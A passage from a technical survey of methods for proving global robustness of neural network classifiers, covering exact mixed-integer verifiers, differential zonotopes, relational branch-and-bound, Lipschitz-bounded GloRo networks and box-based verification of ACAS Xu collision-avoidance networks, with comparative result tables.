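These bounds depend on how far apart the copies can be at that unit rather than on the whole range of z. For h₂, the difference before the ReLU lies between −2ε and 2ε, so y can change by at most 3ε. At ε = 0.1, this limit is 0.3, compared with 0.7 from the basic encoding and a true value of 0.2. In a similar example, Wang and colleagues found that linear relaxation made the output range 10.9 times too wide with the basic encoding and 1.38 times with the interleaved one.

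The algorithm works forward through the network. For each unit, it solves a small problem that covers only a few preceding layers, then passes forward the ranges of the unit's value and of the difference between its values in the two copies. It relaxes most ReLUs but keeps the binary variable for a selected few. Keeping these variables takes longer but gives tighter bounds. The result is sound, but it is incomplete because the certified δ can be larger than the true one.

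Wang and colleagues compared this algorithm with two exact methods, Reluplex and the basic two-copy encoding in a mixed-integer solver. The networks in the table were trained on Auto MPG, a dataset of car fuel consumption, and the perturbation radius was 0.001.

| Units | Reluplex | Exact mixed-integer | Interleaved | True δ | Certified δ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 2 s | 0.1 s | 0.3 s | 0.0583 | 0.0657 |
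| 12 | 130 s | 0.2 s | 0.4 s | 0.0527 | 0.0722 |
| 16 | 8 h | 0.8 s | 1 s | 0.0496 | 0.0653 |
| 32 | over 24 h | 74 s | 5 s | 0.0481 | 0.0673 |
| 64 | over 24 h | over 24 h | 50 s | at least 0.0452 | 0.0731 |

Where the true value is available, the certified value is between 13 and 40 per cent higher. The interleaved method also certified three convolutional MNIST networks, the largest with 5,824 units, in under five hours each at a radius of 2/255. No exact method could compute the true value for these networks, so the group attacked images from the dataset to see how much the scores could change. The certified bounds were less than three times the largest changes they found. A later version replaces the mixed-integer solver with bound propagation on a graphics processor. It takes under three hours per network and narrows the gap between certified and observed changes by 9 to 60 per cent.

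### A case study in cruise control

The same group used a certified bound to argue that a simulated car is safe. The car follows another vehicle, and a convolutional network estimates the distance between them from 24-by-48-pixel camera images. A controller then sets the speed. Local proofs are of little use here because the argument has to cover images the camera has not yet taken. The network outputs a distance rather than a class, so the engineer needs a limit on how much that output can change. The controller's tolerance also determines the acceptable δ, which is otherwise hard to choose.

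A separate analysis of the controller showed that the car stays safe if the estimated distance is wrong by at most 0.14. Wang and colleagues divided the estimation error into two parts. On unperturbed images from the dataset, the network was wrong by at most 0.0730. The global proof showed that a perturbation of up to 2/255 could change the estimate by at most 0.0568. These bounds add up to 0.1298, which is within the tolerance.

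In simulations with adversarial perturbations, the error stayed within 0.14 at 2/255, exceeded it at 5/255, and led to unsafe states at 10/255.

Only the 0.0568 comes from a proof about all inputs. The 0.0730 is the largest error observed on a finite set of images, so the safety argument fails if the network's error on some new, unperturbed scene exceeds about 0.083.

### Softmax confidence in Marabou

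A classifier needs a different fourth part in the query, with a condition on confidence or margin. In a 2024 paper, Athavale and colleagues built such a query for Marabou, the successor to Reluplex. The query searches for two neighbouring inputs in different classes, where the first has a softmax confidence above a threshold. Marabou cannot express "different classes" directly, so the method runs a separate query for each possible class of the first input.

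Softmax is harder to handle because it contains exponentials, and Marabou accepts only piecewise linear functions. With two classes, the softmax probability of the first is a sigmoid, 1/(1 + e⁻ᵈ), where d is the first class's score minus the second's. With n classes, the same formula holds if d is the class's score minus the logarithm of the summed exponentials of the other scores. That logarithm lies between the highest of the other scores and that score plus log(n − 1), so the method bounds the probability using only the class's own score and the highest other score. It then replaces the sigmoid with 35 linear segments that deviate from it by at most 0.005.

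Apart from the small error in the segments, the approximation can understate a probability by up to

(n − 2) / (√(n − 1) + 1)²

The formula gives an error of zero for two classes, about 0.17 for three, 0.33 for five and 0.5 for ten. To certify a three-class network at a confidence of 0.90, a user has to prove the property at about 0.73. The soundness theorem applies only to confidences above 0.5, so the error for ten classes would cover the whole range. The method is therefore practical only for networks with two to five outputs.

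This error can leave a fairness test undecided at some confidence levels. Athavale and colleagues checked whether changing only a person's ethnicity could change the answer of a three-class network that predicts reoffending. They proved that it could not at confidences above 0.999, and the proof took almost three hours. They also found a counterexample with a real confidence of 0.969. Between 0.969 and 0.999, the approximation is too coarse to determine whether the answer could change.

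The robustness tests used networks of up to 50 units trained on four tabular datasets. A binary search took 45 seconds to find the lowest provable threshold, 0.75, for a network that rates credit risk. For the other three networks, which predict income, reoffending and bar exam results, the tool proved robustness at every threshold above 0.5 in 50 seconds or less.

Some of these proofs may mean little. With two classes, as in the income and bar examination networks, the chosen class always has at least 0.5 confidence, so a threshold just above that exempts hardly any inputs. If such a network has a decision boundary among continuous inputs, it can pass only if its confidence stays at or below the threshold everywhere within ε of that boundary. An easy proof more likely means that the network gives nearly every input the same answer. The credit result may also mean little, because the threshold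 held for every input distance tested, from 0.001 to 1.0, as one would expect if the network's confidence rarely exceeded 0.75.

### VHAGaR and the smallest safe margin

Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen work with margins, so they avoid softmax altogether. Their verifier, VHAGaR, looks for the smallest threshold δ at which the one-sided property holds for a given class c. A mixed-integer solver cannot take this problem as it stands, because the property must hold for every x and the solver can only search for particular values. VHAGaR therefore turns the problem round. For each rival class t, it asks the solver to

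maximise δ such that some x in class c has m(x) ≥ δ, and some allowed perturbation of x puts it in class t.

The answer is the largest margin at which an allowed perturbation can still change an input's class. The smallest safe threshold exceeds it by at most the computer's numerical precision. For the one-input classifier with a score difference of 4x − 2 and ε = 0.05, the solver would return x = 0.55 and x′ = 0.5, with δ = 0.2. If any change of class counts as a violation, VHAGaR takes the largest result over all rival classes.

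Because the answer is a number, the user can stop the search early and still have bounds on it. Each pair the solver finds gives a lower bound, since its first input has that margin and still changes class. The solver also rules out pairs with larger margins, which gives an upper bound. The answer always lies between the two bounds, and with enough time they meet. A verifier that works this way is called an anytime verifier.

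Both copies use the same kind of mixed-integer constraints as the small example, but the bounds converge slowly with these constraints alone. VHAGaR speeds up the search in two ways without affecting soundness or completeness.

VHAGaR first looks for relations between corresponding units in the two copies. Suppose a perturbation blackens the top-left pixel of a 4 × 4 image, and each of the four units in the first layer reads one quarter of the image. Three of the units receive the same pixels in both copies, so their values and binary variables must be equal, which removes three binary variables. If the fourth unit has a positive weight on the blackened pixel, its value can only fall or stay the same. It therefore cannot be inactive for the original image and active for the altered one, which rules out one of its four combinations of states. VHAGaR uses these relations and the signs of the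 weights to derive relations in later layers. Where the signs do not determine the relation between a pair of units, it solves a small optimisation problem for that pair.

VHAGaR also generalises adversarial attacks, which ordinarily start from one image and search for a perturbation that changes its class. VHAGaR starts from 10,000 inputs with a wide range of margins, some from a dataset and some random. It uses gradients to adjust the inputs and perturbations together, to raise each input's margin while keeping its perturbed version in the rival class. The best result gives the solver a good lower bound before the exact search begins. If more than 95 per cent of the successful attacks leave a ReLU in the same state, VHAGaR also gives the solver that state as a starting point. A poor starting point can slow the search but cannot make the answer wrong.

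### How VHAGaR performed

The tests covered six networks. Four classify MNIST digits and have 20, 100, 550 and 2,077 units. One with 550 units classifies clothing from Fashion-MNIST, and one with 664 units classifies CIFAR-10 photographs. The perturbations included changes within a perturbation radius, shifts in brightness and contrast, black squares, arbitrary changes to a patch, and small movements and rotations of the image. The tests ran on a server with two terabytes of memory and eight graphics processors, with a limit of three hours for each pair of classes.

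Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen report that the gap between the bounds averaged 1.9 for VHAGaR and 154.7 for Marabou, and that VHAGaR was 130.6 times faster. They do not give a unit for the gaps, which seem to be raw score differences averaged over networks whose largest margins range from 3.3 to 147. Bounds are easier to compare as percentages of the largest margin. Marabou's average upper bound was above 100 per cent in every setting in the main results, which is higher than any margin the network can produce, so it guaranteed nothing. But Marabou was not designed for this task. It checks one threshold at a time, and they ran it in a binary search for the comparison.

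The speed-up also varied widely. For brightness changes on the 20-unit network, VHAGaR took 0.1 minutes and Marabou took 161 minutes. In the slowest cases, both tools reached the time limit.

The same is true of the two techniques for speeding up the search. Together they made VHAGaR an average of 78.6 times faster than its basic encoding across six settings. The ratio was 200 or more in the two settings where the basic encoding ran out of time, and between two and five in the other four. Most of the improvement came from the relations between units, since adding the attack made the search only 1.7 times faster.

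### What the bounds mean for a user

VHAGaR's bounds divide a class's inputs into three groups by margin. If an input's margin is above the upper bound, no allowed perturbation can change its class. If the margin is at or below the lower bound, the user has no guarantee. The input may still be robust, because the bound shows only that some input with at least that margin is not. If the margin is between the bounds, the solver needs more time to determine whether the guarantee holds.

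The table gives some average results, with margins as percentages of the largest margin the network can produce for the class. The last column shows the largest margin of any image in the dataset.

| Dataset | Units | Allowed change | Lower and upper bound | Minutes | Largest dataset margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 20 | brightness up to 0.25 | 28 and 28 | 0.1 | 29 |
| MNIST | 100 | radius 0.05 | 57 and 58 | 3.9 | 73 |
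| MNIST | 100 | radius 0.1 | 80 and 81 | 0.4 | 73 |
| MNIST | 550 | radius 0.05 | 23 and 44 | 180 | 30 |
| MNIST | 550 | 9 × 9 black square near the centre | 36 and 36 | 1.2 | 30 |
| MNIST | 2,077 | radius 0.05 | 25 and 25 | 4.9 | 42 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 550 | radius 0.05 | 30 and 59 | 178 | 46 |
| CIFAR-10 | 664 | 5 × 5 black square in a corner | 15 and 18 | 26 | 43 |

Tight bounds can still be useless in practice. With the 9 × 9 square, VHAGaR found the threshold almost exactly, at 36 per cent, but no image in the dataset had a margin above 30 per cent, so on these averages the guarantee covers none of them. A longer run would not help, because the lower bound is already too high. For the 550-unit network at radius 0.05, a longer run might bring some real images within the guarantee, because the true threshold may be as low as 23 per cent.

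Across all tests, the upper bound averaged 0.9 times the largest margin in the dataset, or 0.69 times when movements and rotations were excluded. So the guarantee often covers only the images that the network classifies with the largest margins. Moving an image by one to three pixels in each direction gave especially high thresholds, between 92 and 99 per cent on the networks tested.

For a developer, the differences between classes may be more useful than the overall threshold. When a 5 × 5 black square covered part of a handwritten 5, a margin of 2 was enough to stop the 550-unit network from classifying it as a 4, but ruling out a 0 took a margin of 13. Estimating thresholds by sampling would be less reliable. For the largest MNIST network at radius 0.05, the threshold estimated from 70,000 images was 12 per cent, while the proven value was 25 per cent.

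### Where exact methods stop

You can't tell from the number of units alone whether an exact method will finish. In tests by Wang and colleagues, a mixed-integer solver failed to solve a 64-unit network within a day. At the same radius, VHAGaR solved a 2,077-unit network in about five minutes but still had a wide gap between its bounds after three hours on a 550-unit network.

Part of the difference is that VHAGaR has to find only the largest margin at which the class can change, so once the solver finds a pair with a large margin, it can discard every branch that cannot exceed that margin. The kind of perturbation also matters. A black square leaves most pixels equal in both copies, which removes many binary variables. A perturbation radius lets every pixel rise or fall independently, so there are no such equalities, and these cases were among the slowest on the 550-unit networks. The main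 CIFAR-10 results cover only black squares and patches.

Even 2,077 units is far smaller than the image classifiers that local verifiers now handle, and more recent work has not obviously closed the gap. Research on mixed-integer methods continues for single inputs, as in *Exploring Solver-Level Warmstarting for Neural Network Verification* (2026). For global properties, *Branch and Bound for Relational Verification of Neural Networks* introduces SABRE, which splits the problem on the differences between the copies but is still incomplete.

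## Bounding how far two runs of the network can differ

Exact methods fail on larger networks because they have to consider too many combinations of ReLU states. It takes less computation to prove a global property by computing an upper limit on how much two runs can differ when their inputs are close. This method is sound, but it can prove the property only if the limit is reasonably tight. How tight the limit is depends heavily on when the verifier compares the two runs.

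### Comparing the runs at every layer

The small network from earlier has inputs x₁ and x₂ between 0 and 1, hidden units h₁ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) and h₂ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂), and output y = h₁ + h₂. Suppose the inputs to the two runs differ by at most ε = 0.1 in each coordinate. Interval arithmetic puts y between 0 and 3 in each run. These ranges alone give a bound of 3 on the difference between the outputs, but the true maximum is 0.2.

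Better ranges would not solve the problem. The true range of y is 0 to 2, so even a perfect analysis of each run would allow a difference of 2. A smaller ε would not help either, because the ranges are computed over the whole input domain and so do not depend on ε.

The verifier can instead track the difference between the two runs from the first layer onwards. Here Δ means a value in one run minus the same value in the other. Δx₁ and Δx₂ lie between −0.1 and 0.1, so the differences entering the two units, Δx₁ + Δx₂ and Δx₁ − Δx₂, lie between −0.2 and 0.2. A ReLU never enlarges a difference, so Δh₁ and Δh₂ also lie between −0.2 and 0.2, and y can change by at most 0.4. This takes about as much computation as interval arithmetic, and the bound on the change in y shrinks as ε shrinks.

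The limit is still twice the true value because the calculation treats Δh₁ and Δh₂ as independent. Δh₁ reaches 0.2 only if both inputs rise by 0.1, in which case x₁ − x₂ stays the same and Δh₂ is 0. The interleaved encoding of Wang and colleagues keeps linear expressions in Δx₁ and Δx₂, which captures part of this dependence and gives 0.3.

### Zonotopes and differential zonotopes

Many verifiers store such linear expressions as a zonotope. A zonotope consists of a centre and a list of directions, called generators, and it contains every point that one can reach from the centre by moving between −1 and 1 times along each generator. For the inputs of the small network,

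x₁ = 0.5 + 0.5e₁, x₂ = 0.5 + 0.5e₂, with e₁ and e₂ between −1 and 1.

Weighted sums cause no loss of precision. The values entering the units are 1 + 0.5e₁ + 0.5e₂ and 0.5e₁ − 0.5e₂, and adding up the sizes of the coefficients gives their ranges, [0, 2] and [−1, 1]. The first unit is always active, so its expression passes through unchanged. The second is uncertain, so the verifier encloses the ReLU between two parallel lines and adds a new generator, e₃, for the position between them:

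h₂ = 0.25 + 0.25e₁ − 0.25e₂ + 0.25e₃

Adding the two units gives y = 1.25 + 0.75e₁ + 0.25e₂ + 0.25e₃, which lies between 0 and 2.5. (Athavale and colleagues use the same network as an example, but with a band twice as wide, and get 0 to 3.)

Each run has its own version of the new generator e₃, so the two versions don't cancel when the runs are compared. Even if both runs receive the same input, subtracting one expression from the other leaves 0.25e₃ − 0.25e₃′, a spurious difference of up to 0.5. This is the same error as in the basic two-copy encoding with relaxed ReLUs, and every uncertain ReLU adds an error of this kind.

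A differential zonotope avoids the error by representing the difference with its own zonotope, alongside those of the two runs. At a weighted sum, the verifier multiplies the difference by the weights. At a ReLU, it bounds ReLU(z) − ReLU(z − d), where d is the difference accumulated so far. If d is zero, the result is exactly zero. Teuber and colleagues developed this technique to compare two versions of a network on the same input, for example before and after removing some of its weights.

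### How TwoSafe represents pairs of inputs

Global robustness compares two runs of one network on different inputs. TwoSafe, the verifier that Athavale and colleagues introduced in 2026, adapts differential zonotopes to this case. The main difficulty is describing the initial pairs of inputs, and three obvious descriptions fail. If both runs use the same generators, the description leaves out pairs with different inputs, so the proof is unsound. If the runs use unrelated generators, the difference between the inputs can be as large as the whole domain. If the verifier adds a perturbation to x to get x′, then x′ ranges from −0.1 to 1.1, so the verifier may report violations at inputs that cannot occur.

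TwoSafe combines a shared generator with two small separate ones. With ε = 0.1, one coordinate of the example becomes

x = 0.5 + 0.45e + 0.05p

x′ = 0.5 + 0.45e + 0.05q

x − x′ = 0.05p − 0.05q

The shared generator e moves both inputs across the domain together, while p and q move them individually within a small region around that position. Athavale and colleagues used the proof assistant Isabelle to prove that these generators cover exactly the pairs of inputs in the domain that are at most ε apart.

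After passing the three zonotopes through the network, TwoSafe checks the symmetric property, which is violated only when both runs give confident answers and those answers conflict. For each pair of different classes j and k, it uses a linear program to search for a point at which class j leads every other class by at least ln(τ/(1 − τ)) in one run and class k does so in the other. This threshold follows from softmax, because if one class has a probability above τ, every other class has a probability below 1 − τ, so the first must lead each of them by at least that much. For τ = 0.9, the lead is about 2.2.

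With more than two classes, an input can have this lead without reaching the confidence threshold, so TwoSafe checks more pairs than the property covers. The extra pairs can produce spurious counterexamples but not false proofs. To check the one-sided property instead, TwoSafe does not require this lead in the second run.

If none of the linear programs has a solution, the property holds. Otherwise, TwoSafe runs the network on the pair that the solver returns. If the violation is spurious, it splits the problem in two and repeats the analysis on each part. TwoSafe splits the problem by halving a generator, because cutting the range of x and x′ at 0.5 would lose the pairs with one input on each side of the cut. Halving e in the example produces one part from 0 to 0.55 and another from 0.45 to 1. The parts overlap by exactly ε, so every pair lies entirely within at least one of them.

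### What TwoSafe proved

The main tests included a network that classifies particles at CERN's Large Hadron Collider and one that recognises activities such as walking or standing from 561 sensor readings. The table shows the lowest softmax confidence threshold, among the few tested, at which TwoSafe proved each property within two hours.

| Network | Inputs | ReLUs | Radius | One-sided | Symmetric |
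|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Particle classification | 16 | 2 layers of 40 | 0.001 | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| Activity recognition | 561 | 500 in one layer | 0.001 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Activity recognition | 561 | 500 in one layer | 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.9 |
| Collision avoidance (ACAS Xu) | 5 | 6 layers of 50 | 0.001 | 0.7 | 0.6 |

Athavale and colleagues report a limit of 15 ReLUs for their earlier Marabou-based tool, although its published tests went up to 50 units. The tool either timed out or reported spurious counterexamples on the particle network, and it ran out of memory at every setting on the activity network.

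Size is again a poor predictor of difficulty. TwoSafe took 1 to 13 seconds per proof on the activity network and never split the problem. The collision-avoidance network has fewer ReLUs, but they are spread over six layers, and proving the symmetric property at a threshold of 0.6 took almost two hours and 168,798 splits. Training probably also contributes to the difference. The activity network's developers used a penalty that pushes weights towards zero, which they had shown to help with other verification problems.

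At radius 0.01 on the activity network, TwoSafe proved the symmetric property for a threshold of 0.9 in 11 seconds, while the one-sided check timed out. At a threshold of 0.6, it found a real counterexample, so the network can give confident, conflicting answers to two inputs that differ by at most 0.01 in each reading. The readings run from −1 to 1, so 0.01 is 0.5% of their range.

A proof at a high confidence threshold covers no inputs if the network never reaches that confidence. TwoSafe checks for this by searching for at least one input that meets the threshold, and it found one for every network except the collision-avoidance network. The tests don't measure the share of ordinary sensor readings on which the networks reach a confidence of 0.9.

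### Splitting on the difference between two units

SABRE, the verifier in *Branch and Bound for Relational Verification of Neural Networks*, divides the problem at hidden units, whereas TwoSafe divides the input space. SABRE checks whether a score can change by more than δ. It starts from RaVeN, a verifier that Banerjee, Xu and Singh published in 2024, which passes linear bounds on the difference through the network. At each ReLU, RaVeN uses the same two lines as the interleaved encoding and tightens them using any further information about the separate runs. For example, if a unit is inactive in both runs, the difference after it is zero.

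In the small network, the difference Δz entering h₂ lies between −0.2 and 0.2, and the two lines keep Δh₂ within 0.1 of Δz/2. When Δz is 0, Δh₂ must also be 0, but the lines allow it to be 0.1. This gap is why the limit on the change in y is 0.3.

SABRE removes the gap by considering the two signs of Δz separately. If Δz is positive or zero, Δh₂ lies between 0 and Δz, so

Δy ≤ (Δx₁ + Δx₂) + (Δx₁ − Δx₂) = 2Δx₁ ≤ 0.2

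If Δz is negative, Δh₂ is at most 0, so Δy ≤ Δx₁ + Δx₂ ≤ 0.2. A single split therefore gives the exact answer. Splitting on whether h₂ is active in one of the runs would leave the limit at 0.3 in both halves, because the unit's state in the other run would still be unknown.

A real network has many units that the verifier could split, and solving a linear program for each one would take too long. SABRE uses the dual of the linear program, a companion problem in which every feasible solution gives a valid bound for the original. One backward pass from the output to the inputs produces a feasible solution whose value is a sum of terms that each belong to one unit. For each possible split, SABRE recomputes only the terms that would change, and it then picks the unit with the largest estimated improvement.

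Fukuda and colleagues built SABRE and tested it on 817 problems, with time limits between seven minutes and two hours. The table shows how many problems RaVeN resolved without splitting, and how many more SABRE resolved. The last column shows how many more a comparable method resolved by splitting on single units, using the better of two variants.

| Problem set | Units | Problems | RaVeN | Added by SABRE | Added by single-unit splitting |
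|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 305 | 230 | 42 | 67 | 12 |
| MNIST, fully connected | 1,034 | 156 | 31 | 54 | 27 |
| MNIST, convolutional | 9,518 | 156 | 23 | 27 | 8 |
| CIFAR-10 | 4,862 | 158 | 10 | 23 | 31 |
| Traffic signs | 6,287 | 117 | 9 | 33 | 24 |

RaVeN and SABRE together resolved 319 problems, or 39 per cent. SABRE added 204 problems to RaVeN's total, but only 116 when it picked units at random.

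Splitting on single units worked better on CIFAR-10, mainly at the smallest distance between the inputs. At 1/256 it resolved 16 additional problems and SABRE resolved 5, but at 3/256 it resolved 4 and SABRE resolved 8. Fukuda and colleagues attribute the advantage of single-unit splitting to the network's many uncertain ReLUs. When the differences are small, each split on a difference removes little of the total error. In a separate test on 45 problems, SABRE's advantage was clearest when the perturbation affected more of the inputs. Each method resolved about 40 problems when an eighth of the inputs were perturbed, but when all were perturbed, SABRE resolved 24 and the better single-unit method resolved 17.

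For images, these proofs are global only within a small box around one seed image, with a radius of at most 12/256. Both inputs can lie anywhere in that box, so each proof covers many more pairs than a local proof, which fixes one input at the centre.

### Why SABRE remains incomplete

The sign of a difference does not determine whether the ReLU is active in either run. If Δz is positive, the difference after the ReLU can be anything from 0 (inactive in both runs) to Δz (active in both), so some of the error can remain after SABRE has split on every unit.

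Suppose two hidden units receive the same value z, which can be positive or negative, and the network subtracts one unit's output from the other's. The result is always zero. Yet if z rises by 0.1 between the runs, SABRE's bounds allow one unit's output to rise by 0.1 while the other's stays the same, so they allow a final difference of 0.1. Further splits on the sign of a difference would not help, since the sign of each unit's difference is already known. Splitting on whether each unit is active would resolve the problem. Combining the two kinds of split remains future work for SABRE, because a verifier would need a rule for when to use each.

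### Lipschitz bounds

TwoSafe and SABRE must repeat their analysis whenever the radius or the input domain changes. A Lipschitz constant K applies to every radius and every input, because two inputs at distance d produce outputs at most Kd apart. The simplest way to find one is to multiply the Lipschitz constants of the network's layers.

If distance means the largest change in any coordinate, a layer's constant is the largest sum of absolute weights entering any one unit. Both layers of the small network have a constant of 1 + 1 = 2, and a ReLU has a constant of 1, so K = 2 × 1 × 2 = 4. An input change of 0.1 can therefore change y by at most 0.4, the same limit that layer-by-layer intervals give. The smallest valid constant for the whole network is 2, because the network is steepest where y = 2x₁.

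Most research on Lipschitz networks uses Euclidean distance, the square root of the summed squares of the changes. A layer's Lipschitz constant is then its spectral norm, the largest factor by which its weights can stretch a vector. Both layers of the small network have a spectral norm of √2, and their product, 2, is the network's exact Lipschitz constant. In larger networks the product is usually too high, because the direction one layer stretches most is seldom the one the next layer stretches most.

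Euclidean radii are not comparable with the perturbation radius ε used so far. A common Euclidean radius for CIFAR-10 photographs is 36/255. It allows one colour value to change by 36 brightness steps if the others stay fixed, but if all 3,072 values change equally, each can change by only 0.65 of a step.

If K is a Lipschitz constant for the gap between the top score and each rival's score, and m(x) is the margin at x, then the network assigns every input closer to x than m(x)/K to the same class as x. Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026) stress in *Lipschitz Thinking* that this check takes little computation, because one ordinary run of the network gives the margin and K has to be computed only once.

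For any radius r, the same inequality proves the one-sided global property with a threshold of Kr, which means that every input with a margin above Kr keeps its class within that radius. For the one-input classifier with a score gap of 4x − 2, K is 4, so a radius of 0.05 gives a threshold of 0.2, which is the smallest valid threshold. VHAGaR may need hours to find the smallest valid threshold, while multiplying layer constants gives a valid one almost at once.

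However, that threshold is too high to be useful for ordinary networks. *Globally-Robust Neural Networks* (Leino, Wang and Fredrikson, 2021) reports an upper bound of more than ten million on the Lipschitz constant of a conventionally trained CIFAR-10 network. At a radius of 36/255, that bound requires a margin of more than a million.

### GloRo networks and abstention

Leino and colleagues therefore include the constant in the training. Their GloRo networks have one additional class, "abstain", whose score is the highest that any rival could reach after a perturbation:

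abstain score = max f(x)ᵢ + Kr over all i ≠ c

As before, c is the class with the highest ordinary score, and K is an upper bound on how fast the gap between two scores can change. The network abstains whenever the margin is at most Kr, so every answer it gives is robust within radius r.

To keep conflicting answers at least r apart everywhere in the input space, the developer applies the rule with r/2. Suppose the network answers two inputs that are at most r apart. Their midpoint is within r/2 of both, and both must have the same class as the midpoint, so the answers agree. This guarantee resembles the symmetric property but uses abstention instead of a confidence cut-off.

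A developer can train a GloRo network with a standard loss function. "Abstain" is never the correct label for a training example, so the loss counts each abstention as a mistake. Training can reduce abstentions by widening the margin or reducing K. Leino and colleagues get somewhat better results from a loss that weighs accuracy and robustness separately. A rough estimate of K is enough during training because the guarantee depends only on the final weights. The developer then computes K accurately after training.

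On CIFAR-10, training reduced the upper bound on K from more than ten million to 15.8. With that bound, a radius of 36/255 requires a margin of about 2.2. The trained network's true constant is at least 11.0, so after training, multiplying the layer constants gave a fairly accurate bound. The values for ordinary networks are huge because their training does nothing to keep the constant small.

With the guarantee, the network is somewhat less accurate and, at larger radii, abstains on many images. The table gives percentages of test images. The last column counts images for which the highest-scoring class was correct but the network abstained because the margin was too small.

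| Dataset | Euclidean radius | Ordinary network, correct | GloRo, correct before abstaining | GloRo, correct and certified | Correct but withheld |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.3 | 99.2 | 99.0 | 95.7 | 3.3 |
| MNIST | 1.58 | 99.0 | 97.0 | 62.8 | 34.2 |
| CIFAR-10 | 36/255 | 85.7 | 77.0 | 58.4 | 18.6 |
| TinyImageNet | 36/255 | 35.9 | 35.5 | 22.4 | 13.1 |

Some of these abstentions are unnecessary. On CIFAR-10, 69.2 per cent of the images kept their correct class under attack, but only 58.4 per cent were certified. The truly robust share lies between the two, so the network withheld correct answers on up to 10.8 per cent of the images only because the bound was loose. It also abstains on some images it would have misclassified, but the table does not include those abstentions.

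Certification itself is very fast with a GloRo network, which took 0.4 seconds to check the whole CIFAR-10 test set. A method that computes a separate bound around each image took 5.8 seconds and certified 51.3 per cent of the images. Randomised smoothing, which classifies many noisy copies of an image and takes a majority vote, certified 64.2 per cent but took more than ten hours, and its guarantees hold only with high probability.

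The steepest region anywhere in the input space determines the global constant, but Leino and colleagues prove that using a single constant need not, in principle, reduce the number of inputs that can be certified. If a network certifies a finite set of inputs using separate local constants, inputs from different classes in that set must be more than two radii apart. This leaves room for another classifier whose score rises at a constant rate with distance from the boundary. It gives the same answers on those inputs and certifies them all with one global constant. The theorem does not show that training will find such a classifier, and the abstentions in the table suggest that in 2021 it often did not.

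### Lipschitz networks since 2021

The most common design today fixes every layer's constant at 1, as Brau and colleagues explain, which keeps the whole network's constant at or below 1. With two classes and Euclidean distance, the gap between the scores can then be scaled so that it never exceeds the distance to the decision boundary. Near the boundary, the gap equals that distance if it changes at a rate of exactly 1. Where the rate is lower, the certificate is smaller than it could be. Designers therefore often use orthogonal weight matrices, which preserve the length of a vector. According to *Fast and Flexible Robustness Certificates for Semantic Segmentation* (2025), enforcing orthogonality adds little computation to training. The paper also extends the certificates from classifying whole images to labelling every pixel.

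Certified accuracy has improved gradually. *LipNeXt* (2026) lists earlier results for comparison. On TinyImageNet at a radius of 36/255, GloRo certified 22.4 per cent of images and BRONet (Lai et al., 2025) certified 29.0 per cent. BRONet's accuracy without certification was 41.2 per cent, and its certified share fell to 12.1 per cent at three times the radius. On CIFAR-10, a 2023 network with 236 million parameters certified 64.8 per cent at 36/255.

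LipNeXt increases the size to more than a billion parameters and reports better results than its predecessors on nearly every measure. At the largest radius on CIFAR-10, an older network still certifies more images, but it is less accurate overall. No verifier in the previous sections handles networks near a billion parameters, but the comparison is uneven because these networks were built to be certified, while a verifier has to work with whatever network a developer has already trained. The approach also doesn't extend directly to every architecture. Brau and colleagues note that standard attention layers, the main component of transformers, need separate treatment because they do not in general have a finite Lipschitz constant.

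Semidefinite programming, a form of optimisation over matrices, can find a smaller valid constant than multiplying the layer constants does, because it takes the interactions between layers into account. However, the optimisation problem grows quickly with the size of the network. *A Scalable Approach for Safe and Robust Learning via Lipschitz-Constrained Networks* (Abdeen, Kekatos and Jin, 2025) replaces the large matrix constraint with smaller ones for each layer, projected onto random low-dimensional subspaces. The paper reports competitive accuracy and tighter bounds on datasets up to ImageNet. A matrix inequality that holds on a subspace can fail elsewhere, so a developer who needs a guarantee should still compute a full bound after training.

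Instead of using a single constant for all inputs, *ECLipsE-Gen-Local* (2025) computes upper bounds that hold only within a chosen region, where the network may be much less steep than at its worst point. In a comparison of two networks with at least 98 per cent accuracy, one of them trained for robustness, these bounds matched how often attacks succeeded. The value of such a bound for a deployed system depends on whether the region contains the inputs the system will receive.

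## Proving robustness over the conditions of use

A proof over every possible input can fail because of inputs that nobody will submit, such as visual noise. A developer usually needs a guarantee for the operating domain, meaning the inputs that correspond to the intended conditions of use. The hard part is describing those conditions in a form that a verifier can process.

### Cutting the operating domain into boxes

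The conditions of use are easiest to describe when every input is a physical quantity with known limits. An ACAS Xu network has five inputs: the distance to the other aircraft, the direction in which it lies, its relative heading, and the speeds of both aircraft. The network's five possible advisories are "clear of conflict" and a weak or strong turn to the left or right. Dividing the range of each input into ten equal parts gives 10⁵ = 100,000 boxes. A verifier can then check whether the advisory stays the same throughout each box.

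MathWorks' *Verify Global Stability of ACAS Xu Neural Networks*, a worked example for MATLAB users, divides each input's range into twelve parts, which makes 248,832 boxes. The verifier took 16 seconds. It proved 88,334 boxes, or 35.5 per cent, reported no violations, and left the other 160,498 unproved.

A box can remain unproved because the verifier's bounds are too loose or because a decision boundary runs through the box. In the second case, the advisory changes within the box, so no verifier could prove it constant. The change need not be a defect, because each box spans about 5,000 feet of distance and 30 degrees of each angle, and the right advice may well differ between its corners. If the network gives more than one advisory, some boxes in any such grid must contain a change, so if the tool reports no violations, that means only that it did not find any.

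In all 88,334 proved boxes, the advisory is "clear of conflict", so the proof covers none of the situations in which the network advises a turn, which are the ones the system exists to handle. The 35.5 per cent is a share of the domain's volume, not of real encounters between aircraft. As with local robustness, the proofs show only that the advice is consistent, so it could still be wrong.

Smaller boxes let a verifier prove more of the domain, but the computing time rises quickly. Doubling the number of parts per input multiplies the number of boxes by 2⁵ = 32. At the same speed, 24 parts would take about nine minutes, 48 parts four and a half hours, and 96 parts six days. A decision boundary has one dimension fewer than the domain, so each doubling multiplies the number of boxes it crosses by only about 2⁴ = 16. No verifier can prove those boxes robust, and their share of the total roughly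 halves with each doubling but never reaches zero. A developer can save time by dividing only the unproved boxes, as branch and bound does.

Analyzing each box separately also misses pairs of inputs that straddle a border. MathWorks proposes repeating the analysis on 32 overlapping grids, each shifted by half a box width along a different combination of coordinates. Any two inputs no more than half a box width apart in every coordinate then share a box in at least one grid. However, the example's code shifts the grids by a whole box width, which puts them back on the original grid, so the largest bound on how far the scores can move is the same with 32 grids as with one, about 205,590. Halving the shift in the code would produce the intended overlapping grids.

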